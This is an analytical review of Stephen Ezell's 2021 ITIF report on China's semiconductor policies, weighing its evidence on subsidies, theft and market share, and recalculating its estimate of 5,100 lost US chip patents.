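# Stephen Ezell's "Moore's Law Under Attack": the 2021 ITIF report on China's semiconductor policies

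## The report, its author and the chip industry it describes

*Moore's Law Under Attack* is a report on China's semiconductor policies by Stephen Ezell, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. ITIF published it on 18 February 2021. Semiconductors, or chips, are the components that process and store data in electronic equipment. Ezell argues that the Chinese government has used subsidies, state-backed takeovers, intellectual property theft and forced technology transfer (requiring foreign firms to share their technology in exchange for market access) to win chip sales for weaker Chinese firms. Stronger firms elsewhere, he says, lose those sales and have less to spend on research, so chips improve more slowly. He estimates that there would have been about 5,100 more US semiconductor patents in 2019 without these policies.

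### Ezell and ITIF

Ezell was ITIF's vice president for global innovation policy when the report came out, and is now an executive vice president. His background is in business and policy, not engineering. According to ITIF's *Stephen Ezell* page, he has a degree from Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, developed services for NASDAQ-listed companies, and co-founded a consultancy that studied innovation in service industries. He wrote the book *Innovation Economics* (2012) with Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder and president, whom he thanks for input on the chip report.

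Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 as a nonprofit and nonpartisan institute. In its statement of principles, ITIF describes innovation as almost always beneficial and wants governments to raise incomes by speeding it up. It would let businesses, including large corporations, compete with few restrictions. It also wants "limited, but smart state action" to support research and skills, so its position is not quite a free-market one. It favours deeper trade integration only where governments leave the decisions to companies acting on commercial grounds. Anyone who had read these principles could have guessed most of the report's conclusions, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely but not to dismiss it.

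Chip companies help to pay for ITIF's work. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. In July 2026 it included Infineon, Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Samsung, Texas Instruments and TSMC, along with the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US industry's trade body. Ezell argues that firms like these lose sales to Chinese competitors. But the list dates from five years after the report, so it doesn't show who was funding ITIF in 2021, and it gives no amounts. Some of ITIF's money at the time came from foundations. The Hewlett Foundation, in *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, records a general grant of $100,000 in November 2020. Atkinson (2021), in *Industry by Industry*, his summary of five industry studies including one on chips, reports that the Smith Richardson Foundation supported ITIF's wider project on China and innovation.

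The SIA is also Ezell's source for market shares and factory costs. A trade body probably has the best numbers on its own industry, but it has a stake in that industry.

### Moore's Law and process nodes

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip with more of them can do more computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Chips are cut from silicon discs called wafers in factories called fabs, and Ezell cites an almost 10-million-fold increase in the number of transistors per wafer since 1975. That would be about 23 doublings in 45 years, although some of the gain comes from bigger wafers.

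Moore's Law is a trend rather than a physical law. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, it depends on better manufacturing tools, among other things, and there are signs that it has slowed and may be nearing its end. Ezell cites a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Ezell's case depends on the need for this effort, because if chips improved by themselves, which companies earned the money would not affect progress.

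Chipmakers advance in generations called process nodes, which they name in nanometres. A smaller number means a more advanced generation. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Ezell mistakenly writes a millionth, as does ITIF's *An Allied Approach to Semiconductor Leadership* (2020), which has much of the same overview of the industry. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review explains that, for at least a decade, names like "seven-nanometre" have been labels for generations and no longer give the size of anything on the chip.

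In early 2021, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung were making 5 nm chips in volume, Intel was moving from 10 nm to 7 nm, and China's SMIC was at 14 nm. Ezell says Chinese firms are "usually" two generations behind the leaders. His factory cost figures cover 14–16, 10, 7 and 5 nm chips, and on that scale SMIC was three steps behind TSMC and Samsung.

### Who designs chips and who makes them

Until the 1980s most chip companies designed and made their own chips. Companies that still do, such as Intel, Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix, Texas Instruments and Infineon, are called integrated device manufacturers. In 1987 Morris Chang founded TSMC to make chips that other companies had designed. Companies that do this, including SMIC, are called foundries. Foundries allowed chip companies to operate without their own factories. These "fabless" companies, such as Nvidia, Qualcomm and AMD (which used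 to have its own factories), design chips and pay a foundry to make them. US companies had 65 percent of fabless sales in 2019.

Other companies take the finished wafers and assemble, test and package the chips. The US International Trade Commission, which Ezell cites, estimated that this last stage adds 10 percent of a chip's value, while design and manufacture add 45 percent each. A small group of companies supplies the fabs with equipment, notably ASML in the Netherlands and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. No country covers the whole chain, and each tends to be strong in a part of it. South Korean firms, for instance, had 65 percent of the market in memory chips in 2019, while US firms had 61 percent in logic chips, which carry out computations.

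Each new generation of chips costs more than the last. Ezell's figures for design, from a 2020 paper by Alex Capri of the Hinrich Foundation, rise from about $300 million for a 7 nm chip to almost $550 million for a 5 nm chip. The SIA's averages for a new fab rise less steeply, from $13 billion at 14–16 nm to $15 billion at 10 nm, $18 billion at 7 nm and $20 billion at 5 nm. These averages are rough guides, presumably because the cost depends on how many wafers a fab can process. TSMC, for example, priced its planned 5 nm fab in Arizona at $12 billion. A state-of-the-art fab can cost up to $40 billion to build and operate over ten years.

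Few companies can afford to keep making leading-edge chips. About 20 years before the report, almost 30 firms made them. By 2020 only five did: Intel, Samsung, TSMC, Micron and SK Hynix. The count comes from a talk that Dan Hutcheson of VLSI Research, a market research firm, gave at an SIA event in July 2020. Micron and SK Hynix make memory, so only three firms still made leading-edge logic chips. Ezell attributes the decline to cost, and China can't have been the main cause, because Chinese firms sold so little for most of those years. With so few firms left, the industry's pace depends on a few companies' research budgets.

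### Sales and factories in 2019

How large China looks in this industry depends on whether one counts companies or buildings.

| | Share of world chip sales, by seller's headquarters | Share of world fab capacity, by location |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 11% |
| South Korea | 19% | 28% |
| Japan | 10% | 16% |
| Europe | 10% | 3% |
| Taiwan | 6% | 22% |
| China | 5% | 12% |

A chip that Qualcomm sells and TSMC makes in Taiwan counts toward American sales and Taiwanese factory capacity. This mostly explains why the United States has nearly half of the world's chip sales but about a ninth of the capacity. China's share of capacity is larger than its share of sales, partly because foreign companies own many of the fabs there. Ezell expected Chinese companies to hold 57 percent of the country's capacity in 2021. If the split was similar in 2019, they held about 7 percent of the world's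 capacity that year, out of the 12 percent located in China.

In the sales column, Taiwan's 6 percent share of a $412 billion market is about $25 billion, yet TSMC alone was heading for revenue of $45 billion in 2020. The SIA's shares must therefore leave out most foundry revenue. This avoids counting the same chip twice, once when TSMC bills Qualcomm and again when Qualcomm sells it, but it also means that SMIC, the Chinese firm at the centre of the dispute, contributes little to China's 5 percent. Later in the report, Ezell gives a broader count of the 136 largest semiconductor companies, including foundries and packaging firms, in which China's share is 7.2 percent.

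The sales figures matter most to Ezell's argument because companies fund research from what they sell, wherever their fabs are. The capacity figures bear more on jobs and security of supply, and they were changing faster. China's share of capacity had doubled since 2015, while the US share of sales had slipped by about five points since 2012. American capacity may now be recovering. SIA's *Winning the Chip Race* (2025) projects that it will triple by 2032, which would raise the US share for the first time in four decades.

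### Washington in early 2021

The report came out a month after Joe Biden took office, when two of the previous administration's policies were still unfinished. One was a set of export controls, rules that ban the sale of certain technology abroad or require a licence for it. In August 2020 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, any chip designed or made with US equipment or software. In September it extended licensing to a range of supplies for SMIC, saying the company was a major supplier to the Chinese military. The other was the CHIPS for America Act, a plan for federal support of chip factories and research. Congress had passed it at the end of 2020 as part of the annual defence bill but had not yet funded it, and Ezell urged the new Congress to do so.

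In the *South China Morning Post* article *US-China tech war*, Masha Borak discussed the patent estimate alongside Beijing's drive to rely less on imported technology, a drive that had intensified under the US restrictions. Borak added that the Chinese government has always denied stealing foreign intellectual property.

### Innovation mercantilism

ITIF had been making the general complaint for years. Atkinson used the phrase "Chinese innovation mercantilism" in the title of a report that ITIF (2012) described as a study of nearly all industrial sectors. ITIF (2013) applied the term to countries that try to increase domestic innovation and technology exports by manipulating the international trading system, through methods such as currency manipulation and intellectual property theft. ITIF thus uses "innovation mercantilism" for policies that win market share for a country's high-technology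 firms by unfair means instead of better products.

Ezell illustrates the idea with Apple's iPhone, which helped drive BlackBerry from the market. He argues that innovation gained because customers had chosen a better product. But when a Chinese chip company that lags behind the leaders makes a sale thanks to government support, the money goes to the weaker innovator, and so, he writes, "each sale reduces the pace of global semiconductor innovation".

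Ezell does not object to everything the Chinese state does for its chip industry. He considers it fair to fund basic science, support research consortia and technical education, and offer tax incentives to firms of every nationality. He counts cheap loans from state banks among the mercantilist practices. Three months later, however, Atkinson published a table rating Chinese policies by their effect on global innovation, and he marked "low-cost financing (for Chinese firms only)" as neutral, along with research subsidies that favour Chinese firms. If Atkinson is right, some of the practices Ezell complains about may be unfair without harming global innovation.

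The Apple example also conflates whether a firm won its sales fairly with whether it is a better innovator than the firm it displaced. If a Chinese company with no state support took a tenth of the memory market by selling older chips cheaply, Micron and Samsung would lose as much revenue, and on Ezell's reasoning as much research, as they would to a subsidised company. Atkinson concedes that global innovation could rise if subsidised Chinese firms were more innovative than the rivals they displaced, but he answers that the Chinese firms were technology laggards in all five industries ITIF studied. The unfairness is therefore grounds for a complaint at the World Trade Organization, but the harm to innovation comes from the Chinese firms' lag in technology and lasts only until they catch up.

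### The argument in outline

Ezell argues that unfair Chinese policies shift chip sales from the leading companies to Chinese ones. With fewer sales, he says, the leading companies spend less on research, so the industry can't keep up the pace of Moore's Law.

Ezell does not support each step of his argument equally. More than 20 of the report's 47 pages of text cover China's policies and the growth of its industry, and about six cover the effects on investment, research and patents. He offers very little support for his claims about Moore's Law itself. In the body of the report, he writes only that lower research spending could "potentially" weaken the industry's ability to maintain it, and he calls Moore's prediction "highly reliable" up to the present day. In the summary, however, he writes that the innovation curve is already "bending downward".

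## China's policies and the evidence that they distort the market

Ezell first argues that Chinese chip companies make sales they couldn't make without state support. The Chinese government named semiconductors a key industry in 1956, and in the 1990s it gave the chipmaker Huajing about $300 million and a joint venture with the American firm Lucent. That project took eight years, and by then its chips were outdated. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the government concentrated on attracting foreign chipmakers, with somewhat better results.

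### The 2014 plan and its money

In 2014 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the National Integrated Circuit (IC) Plan, which aimed to make China the world leader in every part of the chip industry by 2030. It called for at least $150 billion from central, provincial and city governments and from state-owned companies. The government set up the National IC Fund to invest in chip companies at home and buy others abroad. In 2015 it issued Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to lead in ten manufacturing industries, including chips.

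The best-known target from these plans is for 70 percent of the chips used in China to be made there by 2025. Ezell attributes this target to the National IC Plan in the 2021 report, but to Made in China 2025 in his August 2024 ITIF report, *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, which also gives an interim goal of 40 percent by 2020.

The $150 billion was a goal, and China had raised $80 billion by 2017, according to an SIA estimate Ezell cites. He describes the Fund as the channel for the whole $150 billion, but by his own figures its first round raised about $23 billion, and a second fund in October 2019 added $28.9 billion.

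Ezell doesn't object to all of this spending. He accepts public investment in digital infrastructure as fair, along with the research, education and tax policies mentioned earlier.

### State ownership and cheap capital

The Chinese state partly owns most of the country's larger chip companies. Its combined stake in SMIC, the country's largest foundry, rose from 15 percent in 2014 to 45 percent in 2018. The memory maker YMTC began as a state-controlled venture with $24 billion of government funding for its first factory in Wuhan. A city investment fund in Hefei helped launch CXMT, another memory maker. One exception was HiSilicon, the design arm of privately held Huawei. According to TechNode (2019), it was the only Chinese firm among the world's 20 largest chip companies by revenue in 2018.

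State shareholding is a subsidy only when the government accepts terms that a private investor would refuse. Ezell's evidence on this comes mainly from *Measuring distortions in international markets*, a 2019 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The study examined the accounts of 21 large chip companies for 2014 to 2018. Four were Chinese: SMIC, Tsinghua Unigroup, Hua Hong and the packaging firm JCET. All 21 companies received government support, which totalled more than $50 billion.

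Government support equaled just over 40 percent of revenue at SMIC, 30 percent at Tsinghua Unigroup and 22 percent at Hua Hong, compared with 3 percent or less at TSMC, Intel and Samsung. The gap was much smaller in dollars, and TechNode notes that Samsung and Intel received sums similar to those of the Chinese firms.

Ezell also reports that Chinese firms received 86 percent of the below-market equity in the study, meaning state investment on terms a private investor wouldn't accept. This is their share of below-market equity, not of all subsidies. The OECD put below-market equity at $5–15 billion for the six firms that received it. In *China’s semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective* (2022), the OECD analysts Sauvage and Steidl attribute about a third of total support to cheap loans and below-market equity together. The rest was grants, tax breaks and similar help.

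The range of $5–15 billion is wide because this kind of subsidy is hard to measure. The OECD estimates the return that investors would normally require from a chip company. If a company with state investors earns less than that in a given year, the OECD counts the shortfall as support. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) object that a new fab can lose money for years before it becomes profitable, so a yearly test makes long-term investment look like a subsidy. They add that a fund with many holdings should be judged on its whole portfolio, since a few big successes may cover the losses. But they also point out that the OECD's method misses companies that failed or never grew large, which would make the estimate too low.

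These objections matter a good deal for SMIC. Grants, tax breaks and other budgetary help came to almost 7 percent of its revenue, according to TechNode, and its below-market loans totalled $695 million over five years, so most of the 40 percent must be below-market equity, the least certain part of the estimate. China still stands out in this study without the equity, because the budgetary help alone is, as a share of revenue, more than twice what TSMC, Intel or Samsung received in all forms.

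Below-market loans also suggest that China's policies distort the market. The three largest borrowers on such terms were all Chinese. Tsinghua Unigroup came first, with $3.4 billion in Ezell's report and $3.14 billion in TechNode's account of the same study. SK Hynix, the largest non-Chinese borrower, had only $34 million.

Ezell argues that such support lets Chinese firms survive on returns that would put a private competitor out of business. All four Chinese companies in the study earned below-market returns in every year from 2014 to 2018. But the support did not keep Tsinghua Unigroup, the largest recipient, from defaulting on its bonds in November 2020 and going through a court-led restructuring.

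The OECD found a direct connection between state equity and the construction of new fabs in China. This is probably the best evidence of distortion in Ezell's report, because it links state funding to factories that add to the world's supply of chips.

### Comparing China with other countries

To compare countries, Ezell uses a 2019 presentation by Peter Cowhey of the University of California, San Diego, who added up each government's 2019 funding for its chip industry. Ezell prints the totals as a percentage of chip sales, but some of these percentages can't be right. The last column below shows them recalculated from the SIA's sales shares and a world market of $412 billion.

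| | Government funding, 2019 | Share of chip sales as printed | Share of chip sales recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $34.2 billion | 137% | 166% |
| Japan | $5.1 billion | 11% | 12% |
| United States | $1.4 billion | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Taiwan | $1.3 billion | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| European Union | $1.0 billion | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| South Korea | $0.7 billion | 0.01% | 0.9% |

The American and South Korean figures should be about 0.7 and 0.9 percent, roughly 70 and 90 times higher than stated. As decimals, these are 0.007 and 0.009, which both round to 0.01, so somebody probably added a percent sign to the rounded decimal. The mistake exaggerates the contrast with China, but the contrast is still large once it is corrected. Even with Ezell's broader count of Chinese chip revenue, $41.3 billion, China's funding equals 83 percent of sales.

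A bigger problem is that Cowhey's definition counts equity and capital investment toward the $34.2 billion, apparently at full value, although a government that buys shares at a fair price hasn't given the money away. If he counted all of the second national fund, announced that October, it would account for most of the total, and the 137 percent would be a ratio of several years of investment to one year of sales.

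In June 2026 the OECD reported lower figures: chip subsidies averaged just over 2 percent of revenue worldwide between 2005 and 2024, but reached nearly 10 percent for firms based in China in 2021 and 2022. These figures cover grants, tax concessions and cheap loans. They can't be compared with the 40 percent for SMIC because they leave out below-market equity, which the OECD has yet to add to its database. They probably understate the gap between Chinese firms and others, since the 2019 study found the largest difference in equity support.

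The OECD calculated that, across 15 industries, subsidies explain almost 60 percent of Chinese firms' gains in world market share between 2005 and 2023, compared with 22 percent for all firms that grew. The OECD gives no separate figure for chips. China rejected the OECD's report as one-sided, according to the South China Morning Post. In *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, the Chinese economists Zhu and Guo studied more than 5,300 listed companies and argued that profits and equity finance now drive China's newer industries more than cheap credit does. Their argument is weaker for chips than for other industries, because the state provides so much of chip companies' equity.

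Unlike the OECD, Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China is not an outlier once one allows for the size of its market. They identified 58 policies for the chip industry in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022 and estimated what each was worth. China spent by far the most, but it came second relative to GDP, committing $42 for every $1,000 compared with South Korea's $51.

This result is less damaging to Ezell's argument than it looks. About $72 billion of South Korea's roughly $77 billion comes from one package announced in 2021, the year his report came out. Without it, South Korea's figure falls to around $3 per $1,000 of GDP. The Chinese total relies on press estimates of provincial spending, which Goldberg and colleagues warn are uncertain and may count some money twice. GDP is also an odd measure for this dispute, because the size of a country's economy does not reduce the harm its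 subsidies do to foreign companies that lose orders.

The same authors used a second method, which infers subsidies from prices. They used some 17,000 survey responses from fabless companies, covering 2004 to 2019, to estimate the cost of making a wafer in each country. If a country's costs were lower than its wages, technology and experience could explain, they treated the difference as a subsidy. Again China did not stand out. This is better evidence against Ezell because it covers the right years. But it leaves out memory chips and research grants, and it would probably miss subsidies for building fabs, which received much of China's support.

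Goldberg and colleagues are most persuasive on history. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all built their chip industries with heavy state support, and TSMC grew out of a government laboratory. China's methods are therefore less unusual than Ezell suggests, even if its spending relative to chip sales was exceptional when he wrote.

### Takeovers, theft and technology transfer

Chinese investors offered more than $30 billion for American and European chip companies between 2015 and 2017. Several deals went through. JCET bought Singapore's STATS ChipPAC for $780 million, including $300 million from the National IC Fund, and a Beijing investment fund bought the American image-sensor maker OmniVision.

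The largest bid, Tsinghua Unigroup's 2015 proposal to buy the American memory maker Micron for $23 billion, failed. Micron turned it down because it expected the US government to refuse on security grounds. Ezell writes that the government blocked the purchase, but the proposal never reached a formal decision. The US government later stopped other deals, including bids for Aixtron, a German equipment maker with a US business, in 2016 and for Lattice Semiconductor in 2017.

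By the time Ezell wrote, Chinese buyers were mostly unable to acquire foreign semiconductor companies. They had made nearly three-quarters of the industry's international acquisitions in 2016, but Sauvage and Steidl describe the surge as brief. Tighter screening in the West and China's own limits on sending capital abroad helped to end it.

Ezell's main example of intellectual property theft also involves Micron. In November 2018, the US Justice Department charged Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese memory company, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, with conspiring to steal Micron's trade secrets. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, which Ezell's 2021 report doesn't mention. After a trial, a federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in February 2024 for lack of evidence.

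The report has stronger evidence for other cases of theft. In June 2020 a US court convicted Hao Zhang, a Chinese national, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets from two American chip firms, Avago and Skyworks. In 2016 a TSMC engineer took secrets that he meant to sell to a state-owned foundry in Shanghai. These cases show that theft happened, but not how much of Chinese firms' sales depends on it. Ezell's largest number, a cost to the US economy of up to $600 billion a year, covers every industry, so it can't be used to estimate that share.

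On forced technology transfer, Ezell cites a 2017 survey by the US Commerce Department. Twenty-five American companies, with combined annual sales of more than $25 billion, reported that China had required them to form joint ventures, transfer technology or both in exchange for market access. Ezell doesn't say how many companies took part, so we can't tell from the survey how common the practice was. But $25 billion is a significant amount, roughly an eighth of American chip companies' annual sales.

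Some evidence suggests that China pressed foreign companies to share technology less in chips than in other industries. Goldberg and colleagues cite John Minnich, who argues that until the 2010s China bought too few chips for its own final use to dictate terms to foreign chipmakers. It wrote technology-sharing rules into its policies for cars and wind turbines, but not for chips. Minnich adds that China's bargaining power has since grown and that the pressure has become informal, which makes it harder to detect. China did not invent the practice, and South Korea once used its telephone contracts to get Ericsson to share switching technology and train Korean engineers.

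### Did Chinese firms gain sales?

Ezell calls the growth in value added by China's semiconductor industry "perhaps the most-significant evidence" of the effects of the country's policies. Value added is the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. China's share of global semiconductor value added rose from 8 percent in 2001 to 31 percent in 2016, while the American share fell from 28 to 22 percent.

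This statistic is weaker evidence than Ezell suggests. It counts everything made in China, including the output of foreign companies' factories, as he acknowledges. Most of the period it covers also came before the National IC Plan, when China was courting foreign chipmakers. The figures also seem to cover more than chips. They show Chinese value added of $120 billion in 2016, but Ezell elsewhere gives the country's entire chip production that year as $65 billion. Value added can't be larger than production, so the data probably include other electronic components.

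Ezell's broader count of company revenues, which includes foundries, is more useful. In it, Chinese firms' share rose from 4 percent in 2015 to 7.2 percent in 2019. That is a real gain, but much smaller than a rise from 8 to 31 percent. Some of it may have come from buying foreign companies, which adds revenue without winning customers from competitors.

Later figures for market share are hard to reconcile. Ezell's 2024 report cites SIA data that give Chinese firms 7.2 percent of world sales in 2023 and American firms 50.2 percent. A 2025 ITIF report gives them 4.5 and 50.4 percent in 2024. Together, these figures would mean that Chinese firms' sales fell by about a quarter, from $38 billion to $28 billion, in a year when the world market grew strongly. A change in counting method seems more likely. Like the SIA's 2019 shares, the 2023 shares leave out most foundry revenue, and the 2024 shares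 presumably do too. Including SMIC's 2024 revenue of about $8 billion would add roughly a percentage point to China's share. On any of these counts, Chinese firms have a small share of the market and American firms have about half.

### Targets and technology since 2021

China missed its 70 percent target by a wide margin. In August 2024, Ezell expected it to make only about 30 percent of the chips it needed by the end of 2025. How much progress that represents depends on the starting point, and his 2021 report gives two. It says that domestic production met 33 percent of demand in 2016, but also that production was $19.5 billion in a $124.6 billion market in 2019, or 16 percent, with Chinese-owned companies supplying only 6 percent of the market.

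Ezell judged in 2024 that China was about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing advanced logic chips. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, had put the gap at ten years. Dan Hutcheson, the analyst behind the 2021 report's count of leading-edge firms, said Chinese companies were still two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. Years of subsidy had let them keep pace with the leaders but not narrow the gap.

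SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2023, when one appeared in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. At the end of 2025, its best process was still slightly behind the 5 nm generation that TSMC had reached in 2020, while TSMC was starting volume production at 2 nm. Ezell's estimate of a five-year lag therefore still looked about right. Chinese toolmakers were further behind. Their best machines in 2024 made 28 nm chips.

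Ezell expected the most damage in the memory market. He quoted warnings that YMTC and CXMT would expand without regard to profit, flood the market and drive competitors out, as had happened in solar panels. He also credited YMTC with up to 5 percent of the market for DRAM, a computer's working memory, although YMTC makes flash memory, which stores data.

A glut did come in 2022 and 2023, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all lost money. But the main cause was a slump in demand for phones and computers after the pandemic, when the whole industry had built too much capacity. None of the three left the market. By late 2025, demand from AI data centres had turned the glut into a shortage, and prices were rising steeply. Ezell wrote in 2024 that YMTC and CXMT seemed to have fallen behind the pace of the leaders since about 2020.

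Chinese firms have made more headway in older chips, of 28 nm and above, which are used in cars and household appliances. These chips have become a target of US trade action since the report. Ezell found that Chinese firms compete in this market more on price than on innovation. If subsidies are taking sales from foreign companies, they are most likely doing so here rather than at the leading edge that Moore's Law describes.

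## How lost sales are supposed to slow innovation

A chip company pays most of the cost of a new chip before it sells any. Once engineers have finished the design and the fab is running, each extra chip costs little to make. A 5 nm design that costs $550 million adds $55 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 10 million, but only $11 if it sells 50 million. Ezell also cites a 1994 paper by the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, who found that unit costs fell by about 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. So a company that loses sales has higher unit costs as well as less revenue.

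Chipmakers have little time to earn back their investment, because a generation of chips stays at the leading edge for two to four years. Each generation also has to fund the next, so profits from 10 nm chips pay for the 7 nm fab. Ezell concludes that the industry needs access to large markets, competition on market terms, and little theft of intellectual property, and he argues that the Chinese government undermines all three.

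Ezell reports that US chip companies earned about $75 billion from sales to China in 2018, or 36 percent of their revenue. In early 2018 China provided over 60 percent of Qualcomm's revenue and over 50 percent of Micron's. But he says about half of China's chip imports leave the country again inside phones and other products, so much of this demand comes from customers elsewhere. He also argues that a company can't recover its research costs if competitors steal and copy the results, and that making a memory chip takes over 1,000 steps that are worth copying. He doesn't estimate how much less research companies have done because of theft.

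Sales could affect research by providing the cash to pay for it and by making it worth doing, because a company will spend more on developing a chip if it expects to sell more of them. Ezell writes mostly about cash. But by his figures, the non-Chinese companies he compared kept 19.4 percent of their revenue as net profit in 2019, so most of them could have spent more on research if they had thought it worthwhile. For them, the prospect of fewer customers was probably a bigger threat than a shortage of cash.

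### Ten companies and two newcomers

Ezell borrows an example from James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, to show how subsidies reduce research. In the example, the world buys a billion chips a year from ten companies, each with a tenth of the market. China then subsidises two more companies, and each of the twelve ends up with about 8 percent. Some of the original ten go out of business and others cut their research. Lewis concludes that innovation will slow unless the Chinese companies do as much research as the others, which he thinks they can't yet do.

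Suppose each chip in the example costs a dollar and the original companies spend 17.4 percent of sales on research, the American average for 2018. That comes to $174 million. After the newcomers arrive, the original companies sell a sixth less and spend $145 million on research. If the newcomers spend 8.4 percent of sales, the Chinese average, they add $14 million. Total research spending falls by about 9 percent.

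Lewis gives the newcomers a sixth of the market, but Chinese companies had only 7.2 percent in 2019 by Ezell's broader count. Ezell assumes they would have had a third of that share without unfair policies. With the same research percentages, those policies reduced the world's chip research by about 2.5 percent. If progress is proportional to research, a doubling that would have taken 24 months takes less than three weeks longer.

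Even this probably overstates the loss in 2019, because it assumes every non-Chinese company spends as large a share of its sales on research as an American one. Ezell puts that share at 9.9 percent in Taiwan, 8.8 percent in Japan and 7.3 percent in South Korea. On these figures, total research would rise slightly if a Chinese memory maker took sales from a South Korean one. He warns that the South Korean figure covers all of Samsung, which also makes phones and televisions, and that Chinese companies have reasons to exaggerate their research. But the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025) also shows only American companies far ahead of Chinese ones, at 17.7 percent compared with 9.2 percent. South Korean and Taiwanese companies are just below 12 percent, and Japanese ones are at 5.7 percent.

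The effect would be much larger if, as Ezell fears, China did in chips what it did in solar panels. If subsidised Chinese companies took 40 percent of the market from companies that spent as much on research as American ones, and still spent 8.4 percent of their sales on it, total research spending would fall by a fifth. A doubling would then take about 30 months. His argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about the future than as an account of 2019.

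A lower research budget doesn't always mean slower progress. Intel spent about $13.7 billion on research in the year Ezell cites, several times as much as TSMC, although Intel's budget also covered chip design. TSMC still overtook Intel in manufacturing, and in July 2020 Intel announced that its 7 nm process was at least a year late.

### Does research follow revenue?

Ezell's statistical evidence is the correlation between chip companies' revenue in one year and their research spending in the next, which he reports as 0.93. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one. But his endnote gives 0.91 for the next year's spending and 0.93 for the same year's, so he seems to have printed the wrong figure. Later in the report he gives 0.89 for the next year's spending, apparently from the same data.

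These differences matter less than the data, which cover Intel, Micron, SK Hynix and TSMC from 2010 to 2019. Ezell added the four companies' figures together, leaving ten annual totals. Both revenue and research grew over the decade, and any two things that grow steadily will correlate. If one grows by 7 percent a year for ten years and the other by 4 percent, their correlation is above 0.99, even if they are unrelated. The correlation also doesn't show which causes which, since good research leads to better chips and more sales.

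It would be better to look at what companies do when their sales fall. Micron, one of the four, raised its research spending by about 14 percent in its 2019 financial year, even though its sales dropped by 23 percent. The Semiconductor Industry Association writes that research spending across the US industry tends to stay high "regardless of cycles in annual sales". When sales collapsed in 2001 and 2002, companies protected their research spending, so it rose as a share of sales.

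A defender of Ezell could fairly reply that companies keep spending on research through a slump because they expect customers to come back, and may stop if a subsidised competitor has taken those customers for good. Research spending and sales also grow at similar rates over long periods. Between 2001 and 2024, US chip companies' sales grew by 6.7 percent a year and their research spending by 7.5 percent. This supports his claim that lost sales slow innovation better than his own correlation does, but it doesn't prove that sales cause research.

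Ezell also sees a sign of harm in falling capital spending, the money companies put into factories and equipment, which he suggests "may reflect" Chinese policies. It fell from 40.8 percent of the industry's sales in the mid-1980s to 33.7 percent in the mid-1990s and 24.2 percent in 2019. But much of that fall happened about two decades before the National IC Plan. The spread of foundries is a likelier explanation for part of it, since a foundry can keep its machines busy with orders from many customers.

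The other sign is that European chip companies' research spending fell from 16.5 percent of sales in 2010 to 13.9 percent. This doesn't fit Ezell's mechanism well, because the percentage should stay the same if companies cut research in line with lost sales.

Sales of chipmaking equipment have since grown faster than Ezell expected. He cited a forecast that they would rise from $62 billion in 2020 to $96 billion in 2025. They reached $135.1 billion, according to the industry's trade association, SEMI (2026), though Chinese chipmakers were among the biggest buyers.

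### The 5,100 missing patents

The report's best-known estimate is that Chinese policies prevented 5,100 US semiconductor patents in 2019, when about 19,500 were issued. Ezell doesn't print his formula, but he gives two assumptions. The first is that non-Chinese firms obtain four times as many patents as Chinese firms for the same sales. The second is that without unfair policies, Chinese firms' market share would be a third of what it is.

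These figures are enough to redo the calculation. If Chinese firms have a share *s* of sales and one patent per unit of sales, and other firms have four patents per unit, the total is *s* + 4(1 − *s*), or 4 − 3*s*. If the Chinese share falls to *s*/3 and other firms take over the lost sales, the total becomes 4 − *s*. Patents rise by a factor of (4 − *s*)/(4 − 3*s*).

| Chinese share of sales | Extra patents if the share falls to a third |
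|---|---|
| 5% (SIA count, 2019) | about 510 |
| 7.2% (Ezell's broader count, 2019) | about 740 |
| 31% (China's share of value added, 2016) | about 3,900 |
| 38% | about 5,100 |

With the market share that Ezell reports, the calculation gives about 740 patents, a seventh of his estimate of 5,100. Even if Chinese chip companies had disappeared, the gain would have been only about 1,100 patents. Chinese companies would have needed 38 percent of the world market for the gain to reach 5,100, and even China's share of value added is lower than that. Ezell may have used another input, but the report doesn't mention one.

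The fourfold difference in patent intensity is also doubtful, because Ezell seems to have taken it from a comparison with GDP and applied it to sales. Just before using it, he reports 310 patents per $1 billion of GDP for US chip firms and 77 for Chinese ones, a ratio of about four to one. He must mean per $1 trillion, since 310 per $1 billion would give the American firms more than six million patents.

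If the figures are per trillion, the five American companies Ezell counted had about 6,600 patents and the nine Chinese ones about 1,100. The American companies were on track for about $140 billion in sales in 2020, or 47 patents per $1 billion. Dividing the nine Chinese companies' patents by the 2019 revenue of all Chinese chip companies, $41.3 billion, gives 27 per $1 billion. The ratio is then less than two to one, and the estimate falls to just over 400 patents.

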